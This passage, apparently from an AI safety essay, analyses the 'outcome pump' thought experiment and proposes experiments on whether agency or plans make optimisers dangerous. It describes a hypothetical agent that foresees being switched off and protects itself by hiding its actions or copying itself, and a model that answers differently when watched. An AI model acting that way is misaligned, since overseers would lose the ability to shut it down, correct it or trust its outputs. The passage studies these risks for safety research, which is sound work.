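The Pump persists within a single request, but once the request is finished it stops and does not maintain the result. For example, if the woman runs back inside afterwards, the Pump does nothing.

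It also responds to failure without learning from it, so it doesn't improve with repeated attempts. By contrast, a robot that finds one staircase blocked will try another and remember next time that the first was blocked.

Resistance to being stopped is more complicated. Suppose there is an even chance that a bystander tries to prevent the outcome the user has requested, and that nine attempts in ten succeed. If the Pump resets every future in which the outcome doesn't occur, the chance that the bystander made an attempt in the surviving future is

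(0.5 × 0.1) ÷ (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 1) = 9%

The Pump selects futures in which people don't interfere, although it doesn't model the possibility that they might. This supports Yudkowsky's claim that selecting for a result can produce opposition to interference. However, the Pump doesn't protect itself, so a bystander who tries to smash it will succeed.

An agent with a world model can predict that somebody will try to switch it off, and can protect itself and the outcome by hiding what it is doing or copying itself beforehand. *Agents are dangerous* adds that an agent capable of general search can pursue its goals anywhere its world model covers, and can make itself a more powerful optimiser. These are good reasons to expect a system without agency to be safer, even if the plans it produced were still dangerous.

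### Evidence that would separate the sides

Researchers could test whether removing agency makes a powerful optimiser safe by using the same planner in three ways in a simulated world. In one version, simulated people carry out its first plan without asking for more advice. In another, they return to the planner after every step. In the last, the planner acts by itself. The researchers would then compare how often each version caused serious harm that nobody had requested, across goals ranging from easy to very hard.

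If the danger comes mostly from the plans, the first version should become nearly as harmful as the last as the goals get harder. If it comes mostly from acting on them, the first version should stay much safer, even on goals it achieves as often as the other versions do. A large difference between the first two versions would mean that repeated consultation matters and that a tool's safety depends on how people use it. The researchers would have to compare versions with similar success rates, because a planner that achieves nothing will also do little harm.

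Researchers could test whether goals appear in systems trained only to predict by asking a model for the same probability twice, telling it once that nobody will see the answer and once that somebody will act on it. The test should use events that the answer can't affect, so that an honest prediction would be the same both times. If the answers consistently differ in a way that brings about one particular result, the model is doing more than predicting. Matching answers would be some evidence for Bengio's approach, though a model that recognised the test could also give them.
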